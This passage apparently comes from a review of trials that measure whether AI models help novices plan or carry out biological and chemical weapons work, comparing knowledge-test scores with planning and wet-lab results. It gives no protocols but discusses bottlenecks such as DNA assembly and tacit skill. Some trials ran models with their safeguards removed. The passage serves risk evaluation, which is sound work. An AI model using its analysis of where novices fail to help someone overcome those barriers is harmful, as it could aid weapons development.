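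Most of the outcomes were themselves knowledge or troubleshooting tests, which is a larger problem for predicting practical harm. About 80% of participants with models asked them directly for answers to key questions. The study is good evidence that novices using a model can achieve much of its test performance, but weaker evidence that this would help them do practical work, which is the point in doubt. The programming tasks come closer to testing practical work because participants had to produce working files.

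### Planning trials before reasoning models

In planning trials, participants write a plan for a hypothetical attack and specialists judge whether it could work. The first controlled trials predate reasoning models. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, summarise them. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

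In early 2024, RAND reported on 15 small teams, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (*p* = 0.64). OpenAI then tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the result as at most a mild gain in accuracy that was not statistically significant. Also in 2024, Anthropic found no significant effect for Claude 3 in a trial with 30 experts.

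These trials, especially RAND's, were too small to show that the models gave no help. They do suggest that any benefit from the models of 2023 and early 2024 was not dramatic. Several later trials found clear gains, which may be partly due to reasoning training. But those trials also used different tasks and marking schemes, and some used models with their safeguards removed. Nobody has isolated the effect of reasoning training by having similar people do the same task with otherwise similar models that differ in that training.

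### Anthropic's trials

To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans.

The control group averaged 25%, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reports an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every plan contained at least one critical failure, meaning an error serious enough to make the plan fail.

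Anthropic had judged that the risk would be acceptable if uplift was no more than 2.8 times. Opus 4 was below that limit, but close enough that the company could not rule out an unacceptable risk, which contributed to its decision to add safeguards. The caution was reasonable because the uplift figure depends heavily on the average score of a small control group. If that group had averaged 20%, uplift would have been about 3.2 times, above the limit.

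Anthropic had also set uplift of five times, or a gain of 80 percentage points, as its threshold for significant additional risk. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only four and a gain of 75 points. The trial could therefore provide reassurance if the ratio was low, but it could not have shown significant additional risk by Anthropic's standard.

Later trials used a harder task and more qualified people. PhD biologists with no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares the results for three models.

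| Group | Participants or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone, as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift of 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, which had its own control group. People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six. There were more failures with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, but this may not reflect the models, since the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

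The best protocol with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. If all 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 4.3 per protocol would mean that less than 1% of protocols had none. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable, but on the same assumptions, only about 15% of protocols would have no failures at an average of 1.8. Real failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so these percentages are rough.

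Mythos Preview alone did about as well as the biologists did with its help. These biologists had PhDs, so the inexperience of Zhang and colleagues' participants can't fully explain why models match or beat the people who use them. The agent's slight lead means little, however, because there were only five runs.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists with PhDs to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological event. Expert graders found no plan that the model had greatly improved and that was also likely to succeed, and they judged the results similar to those with earlier models. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. A test that asks only sensible questions would not reveal this weakness.

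### Amazon's trial, including chemistry

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the risk consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger planning trial that covered all four kinds of weapon and had 527 non-expert participants. Those in the biology and chemistry parts had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject.

Each field had three groups, most with about 45 people. The first planned for six hours without a model, then spent four hours on a second day revising those plans with a model. The second only planned without a model, and the third used the model from the start. Specialists marked each plan without knowing which group had produced it.

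The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model significantly improved both new and revised plans, by at least a tenth of the marking scale. An unreleased Amazon model met this standard for radiological weapons, but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. After Amazon added protections, the model no longer met the standard for any of the four weapon types.

The negative results for biology and chemistry are stronger evidence than those of 2024 because the groups were larger. The design also favoured finding an effect on revised plans, because extra time alone could have improved the plans and no group had a second day without the model for comparison. Despite the finding of "no material uplift", revising with the model did improve some non-scientific parts of the chemistry plans, though not the technical ones.

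Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemistry cases, compared with 19% in biology, but the technical quality of users' chemistry plans did not improve much. An evaluator who looked only at the model's explanations would have overestimated how much it helped users.

### Trial results against test scores

Five comparisons between models have both a VCT score and a trial result. For the trial result, the first three use the uplift ratio from Anthropic's planning trials, the fourth uses the number of critical failures, and the fifth uses the average score in Reflection AI's planning trial with 20 novices.

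| Models compared | Higher VCT score | Better trial result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 (1.70 against 1.53) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4, slightly | Claude Opus 4 (2.53 against 1.53) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 (2.53 against 1.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview (57.4% against 48.3%) | Mythos Preview (4.3 failures against 6.6) |
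| Beam and Kimi K3 | Beam (52.0% against 50.5%) | Kimi K3 (6.6 against 0.4) |

The two measures agree in three cases and disagree in two. Neither disagreement is strong evidence that VCT fails to predict uplift. Beam's and Kimi K3's VCT scores differ by the equivalent of fewer than two questions, and one participant accounted for most of Kimi K3's score in the trial. The Sonnet models' ratios are also close, given how small the groups were, and Anthropic used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. The agreements are equally weak evidence, and three of the five comparisons reuse the same three models.

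The size of a difference in VCT scores also poorly predicts the size of the difference in trial results. Opus 4 scored only slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on VCT but had a much higher uplift ratio.

Reflection AI's results show most clearly that a high score doesn't guarantee useful help. Both Beam and Kimi K3 beat the expert reference scores on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, yet the median plan that novices wrote with either model scored zero. Refusals may have held some of the novices back, especially with Beam. The trial shows that people can get very little help from a model with expert-level scores, but it doesn't show that more capable or persistent people would get as little.

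Marking schemes also affect these results. In Anthropic's trial, people with only the internet averaged 25%, while most of Reflection AI's participants scored zero even with a model. Specialists can also disagree about the same plans. In Amazon's trial, technical experts gave the biology plans an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon, while experts on terrorism and security gave them 25%. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later Anthropic model, accepts the company's conclusion that the model can't replace highly specialised weapons expertise, but objects that the evidence relies on subjective judgements from very few experts, including only three for chemistry.

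### From a plan to the laboratory

Trials with real users reveal problems that models' test scores don't measure, such as bad questions, misplaced confidence and useful advice that the user ignores. But participants in these trials never have to obtain or handle materials, and they never find out that a step has failed. A plan can therefore earn high marks even if the person who wrote it could not carry it out. For this reason, Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations. It also notes that the virus protocol would be difficult even for experts to follow.

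The short time limits have the opposite effect, since a real attacker might spend months on a plan. Gupta and colleagues partly allowed for this by telling graders not to mark down brief plans if the participant could probably have supplied the missing detail with more time, but they could not account for what someone might learn by trying a step and getting it wrong.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work. It contrasts Zhang and colleagues' result with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which models did not significantly improve novices' completion of the main tasks. That may well be right, but the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and scoring. Researchers could test this directly by having the same novices write a plan for a harmless procedure and then carry it out, to see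 whether those with better plans got better results.

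## Trials with people working in a laboratory

Few researchers have tested whether AI helps people carry out a procedure in a wet lab. Hong and colleagues, who published one such test in February 2026, described the other public studies of hands-on work, including ones from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, as rare and either very small or short.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science, so some were not new to the subject.

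Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks were measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. Together they resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the middle three made up the core sequence. The organisers kept the tasks biologically separate so that someone who finished them all would not have made anything dangerous.

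Participants were given a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, learn to use the machines and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, and the scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Seventy-six participants had only the internet, and 77 also had AI models. Hong and colleagues chose the models based on their scores on ProtocolQA, the Virology Capabilities Test and Cloning Scenarios. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

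The table compares the success rates that the organisers assumed when they decided how many people to recruit with the rates they observed.

| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with AI | Observed, internet only | Observed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
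| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI helped most with growing cells and least with DNA assembly. The organisers had expected the reverse, because DNA assembly involves a lot of work at a computer, while growing cells depends on sterile technique and a trained eye.

Even the gain in growing cells is uncertain. It narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (*p* = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a significant difference (*p* = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests, and luck alone would then produce at least one significant result nearly one time in five.

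People with AI also worked faster. Half of them had succeeded at growing cells by about day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group, and they typically needed three attempts instead of four. They led at 21 of the 22 recorded steps, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps within a task follow one another and an early lead tends to carry through. In a statistical model that accounts for this, the probability that AI helped people get further is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

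### Why a moderate benefit remains possible

Only nine people finished the core sequence, four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without. These results are compatible with true success rates of about 2% to 13% with AI and about 3% to 14% without, so AI could have halved a novice's chance of finishing or doubled it.

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for a 90% chance of detecting the effect they assumed, but far fewer people succeeded than they had expected. Five people in the internet group finished. If AI doubled the odds, nine or ten people with AI would be expected to finish, but the difference would have been statistically significant only if about 13 or more had finished.

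The researchers later fitted one model to all five tasks. It accounts for differences in skill between participants and uses AI's effect on each task to help estimate its effect on the others. The model estimates that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true value is between 0.74 and 2.62. If AI multiplied the internet group's 6.6% completion rate by 1.42, about 9% of novices would finish, or about 17% at the top of the range.

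The estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the same range as its best estimate of uplift for the average novice. The figure is above 1 even though fewer people with AI finished, mainly because many people succeeded at growing cells, which raises the estimates for everything else. This is reasonable if AI helps similarly with all the tasks. If it helps people grow cells but not assemble DNA, the estimate for the whole sequence is too high.

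Participants also succeeded unevenly, which an average does not show. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about two people in each group would have finished. Five did in one group and four in the other, so a few capable people seem to have done well at everything. A score one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with almost twice the odds of success at growing cells, about as large a difference as access to AI made. Capable people like these matter most for practical harm, but the trial had too few of them to show whether AI helped them.

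### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes an earlier pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. They had to make harmless bacteria produce a human protein, which takes about three days. Five could use o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

Three of the five people with o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without had finished. A laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three people with o1 and two without.

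Staff helped anyone who got stuck, for instance by suggesting how to word another prompt, so the results don't show what people could do without that help. The task was also too easy to reveal much uplift, since most of the internet group completed it. The Los Alamos researchers therefore recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI.

Active Site's results show the drawback of that advice. When hardly anyone finishes in either group, a trial can detect only a large effect. A modest effect is much easier to detect with a task that about half of beginners can do without AI, such as growing cells. Trials can also avoid the problem by following another of the pilot's recommendations, to divide a procedure into segments and let people attempt each one even if they failed the one before.

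The pilot's observations of how people worked were more useful than its counts. In preparatory sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model's instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. This problem seemed to disappear with o1, but people said its answers were often too detailed and slowed them down. Knowledge tests don't lower a model's score for answers that take beginners a long time to read.

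### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the Active Site results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts for completing the core sequence in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column of the table is the figure with AI divided by the figure without it.

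| Group | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The overall forecast of 27% implied about 21 finishers in the AI group, but four people finished. Informed people had expected much more from models that were beating specialists on tests. Righetti, who worked on the trial, writes for METR that the results suggest AI currently poses less risk in biology than most experts had inferred from test scores.

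Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mostly because they overestimated how often novices would succeed without AI. They expected 30% of beginners to succeed with only the internet, and thought AI would raise that rate by about a third, very close to the trial's later estimate of a ratio of 1.32. The forecast increase comes from dividing two medians across just 17 virologists, so it is only a rough guide to what individuals believed. Still, these forecasts don't fit the idea that specialists see hands-on skill as an almost insurmountable barrier. Virologists may have forgotten how hard it was to learn their trade, or how much their teachers helped.

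Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged, and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This fairly small change seems right, given how few participants finished the trial.

The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of people with AI finished, compared with 5% of those without. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. They expected a fivefold higher completion rate in the laboratory to roughly double the risk, which suggests they saw even a wet-lab trial as a loose proxy for practical harm.

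### Wrong choices before the bench work

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on one part of the DNA assembly task, which is done entirely at a computer. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose which pieces of DNA to join and how to join them. Many of the pieces available to them were unsuitable.

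The original trial counted a request for materials as correct if it included the right pieces, even alongside several wrong ones. By that measure, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials chose correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues instead checked which pieces each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA assembly task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
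| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Requested the right pieces, by the original count | 56 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded at the whole task | 12 |

By the original count, 12 of the 56 people who had chosen correctly succeeded (21%), and most of the others seemed to have failed because they lacked manual skill. By the new count, only 29 had chosen correctly, so the success rate was 41%. The computer work and the bench work were about equally large obstacles, because roughly half of those who requested materials had chosen the right pieces and method, and two in five of those then succeeded at the bench.

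The 41% probably overestimates how often everyone in the group would have succeeded after choosing correctly, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, and the group's success rate would have been 32% instead of 16%. Perfect advice on this choice could not have achieved much more than that.

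These counts cover only the group with AI, so they can't show how much the models' mistakes hurt performance compared with having no model. The internet group did slightly better on the whole task, at 18%. Someone would have to review its notebooks in the same way to find out whether it also did better at choosing the pieces.

Even so, wrong advice is a good explanation for the lack of uplift on this task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group did, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

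The models made these mistakes even though the choice closely resembles the DNA-joining puzzles in Cloning Scenarios, one of the tests Hong and colleagues had used to select the models. The best models had passed the experts' score of 60% on that test, but a model that scores just above 60% still gets nearly two in five puzzles wrong, so it was likely to mislead many beginners. In this case, the test may have been a better predictor of the models' help than people realised. They focused on whether a model had beaten the experts, but its error rate was more useful to someone who had to rely on its answer.

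Participants also had to realise which files and details to give the model, which the test doesn't require.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. Their analysis resembles the search for correlates of uplift that SecureBio proposed, but nobody has yet shown that people do better with the corrected advice. Reilly and colleagues tested agents on real laboratory decisions and found that newer models still make other mistakes.

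### Whether tacit knowledge is the barrier

Some commentators thought the trial confirmed that tacit knowledge protects against misuse. The Connected Ideas Project, an online publication, used it to argue that biology depends on sterile technique, muscle memory and noticing when cells look wrong, skills that tests rarely measure.

The strongest reply came from other SecureBio staff in October 2026. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use “tacit knowledge” for skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They estimate that learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and that learning to work out the cause of an unfamiliar failure takes years.

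Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard without a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it within eight weeks. Half of that group took about 45 days or less, which fits the estimate of weeks without supervision.

Jia and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work in a team or from teachers, often over several years, but not that someone could learn it alone.

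Other results from the trial suggest that bench skills still matter. Of the 29 people with AI who had the right pieces and method, 17 failed to assemble the DNA correctly. Participants could try to produce the virus only after they had grown cells successfully. Of those who qualified, about 21% of the internet group and 26% of the AI group produced the virus. That gap is smaller than the one between the full groups, so part of AI's apparent advantage at producing the virus came from more people in the AI group qualifying to try.

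A skill can be a barrier without limiting the uplift from AI, which depends on whether AI lowers the barrier by more than the internet does. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Videos seem to teach some manual skills better than written advice, and everyone in the trial could watch them.

If manual skill is the main obstacle, knowledge tests will overstate further gains in practical help, because once a model's advice is good enough, improving it won't improve people's manual skill. If wrong advice is the main obstacle, better models should give more practical help, and tests of the particular decisions that people got wrong should help predict how much. The trial suggests that both obstacles matter, in different proportions for different tasks, so no single conversion from test scores to practical help is likely to work.

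### How novices used the models

Poor prompting is another possible reason for the small effect. People with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but the models' output per person over the trial ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model judge whether cells were healthy. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

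Heavier users did no better at growing cells, but this is only weak evidence that better prompting wouldn't help. For each standard deviation of extra use, the confidence interval runs from somewhat lower odds of success to almost three times the odds. People may also have asked more questions because they were struggling, which would hide any benefit.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that novices working at a computer had four times the odds of answering correctly when they used models of about the same generation. Those participants were not expert prompters either, so poor prompting alone can't explain why AI helped so much less in the laboratory. But prompting takes more skill in the laboratory, where someone whose cells are dying has to work out what to ask instead of pasting in a quiz question.

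The effects of prompting and wrong advice are also hard to separate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do. The same beginner might therefore get a useful answer to the same vague question today.

Test questions carefully worded by specialists would not reveal this difference between models. At 23 prompts a day, the trial must have produced around 60,000 messages from people with little laboratory experience. Evaluators could use some of these messages as test questions without correcting the wording.

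### Whether the trial was too short

The trial gave each person at most 156 hours in the laboratory. By about day 45, half of the internet group had still not succeeded at growing cells, so many people had little or no time left to produce the virus. The AI group reached the same point about two weeks sooner. In a longer trial, that head start might have let more people finish.

The AI group's lead might also have disappeared, because the internet group would have had time to catch up. AI would then save time without changing what people can eventually do. That could still matter to an attacker who might otherwise run out of money or patience.

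If the trial was too short, test scores may predict practical help better than its main result suggests. The results give this some support, because AI's advantage was clearer in early progress than in completion. They don't support it for DNA assembly, where the AI group lost its lead at the last step. More time would not have helped anyone who kept relying on the same wrong advice.

The trial's conditions could also have made the main result misleading. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But they stopped both groups from emailing, messaging or posting on online forums, though participants could read the forums. A real beginner could ask people for help, and might then need AI less.

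### Newer models, trained people and chemistry

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models, although METR has proposed running such trials regularly. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to finish the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the transcript analysis, which gives some reason to expect higher percentages.

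A repeat trial of the same size would be too small to settle the question, because in a group of 77 the difference between 5% and 7% is one or two people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from a 6.6% baseline, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group. It would be cheaper to concentrate on tasks that more beginners can finish, or on DNA assembly, where newer models should visibly improve results if wrong advice was the problem. One group could use a 2025 model, another a 2026 model and a third only the internet. That would show whether correcting the models' mistakes changes what people achieve, which comparing AI with the internet alone can't.

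The same approach could test the effect of reasoning training. Los Alamos gave people o1, and Active Site gave them a changing mixture of models, most of them trained to reason. Neither trial had a group that used a similar model without that training, so neither can show whether the training made the models more useful for laboratory work.

Both trials also tested only novices, and models may help experienced people more, as SecureBio's scientists expected GPT-5.5 to do. Righetti warns that trials with experts will be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. Until someone runs one, the small effect on novices doesn't show that the effect on people with some training is also small.

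The results can't be applied to chemistry either, since both trials involved only biology. Active Site suggests chemical synthesis as a possible subject for later trials, and the company Signature Science designs tests of how much AI helps with laboratory work in both fields. Chemistry may be harder to study this way because a failed reaction can injure the person doing it, while a failed cell culture usually just delays a beginner by a few days. The organisers would probably have to supervise more closely, which could itself help people succeed, as the staff's help probably did at Los Alamos.
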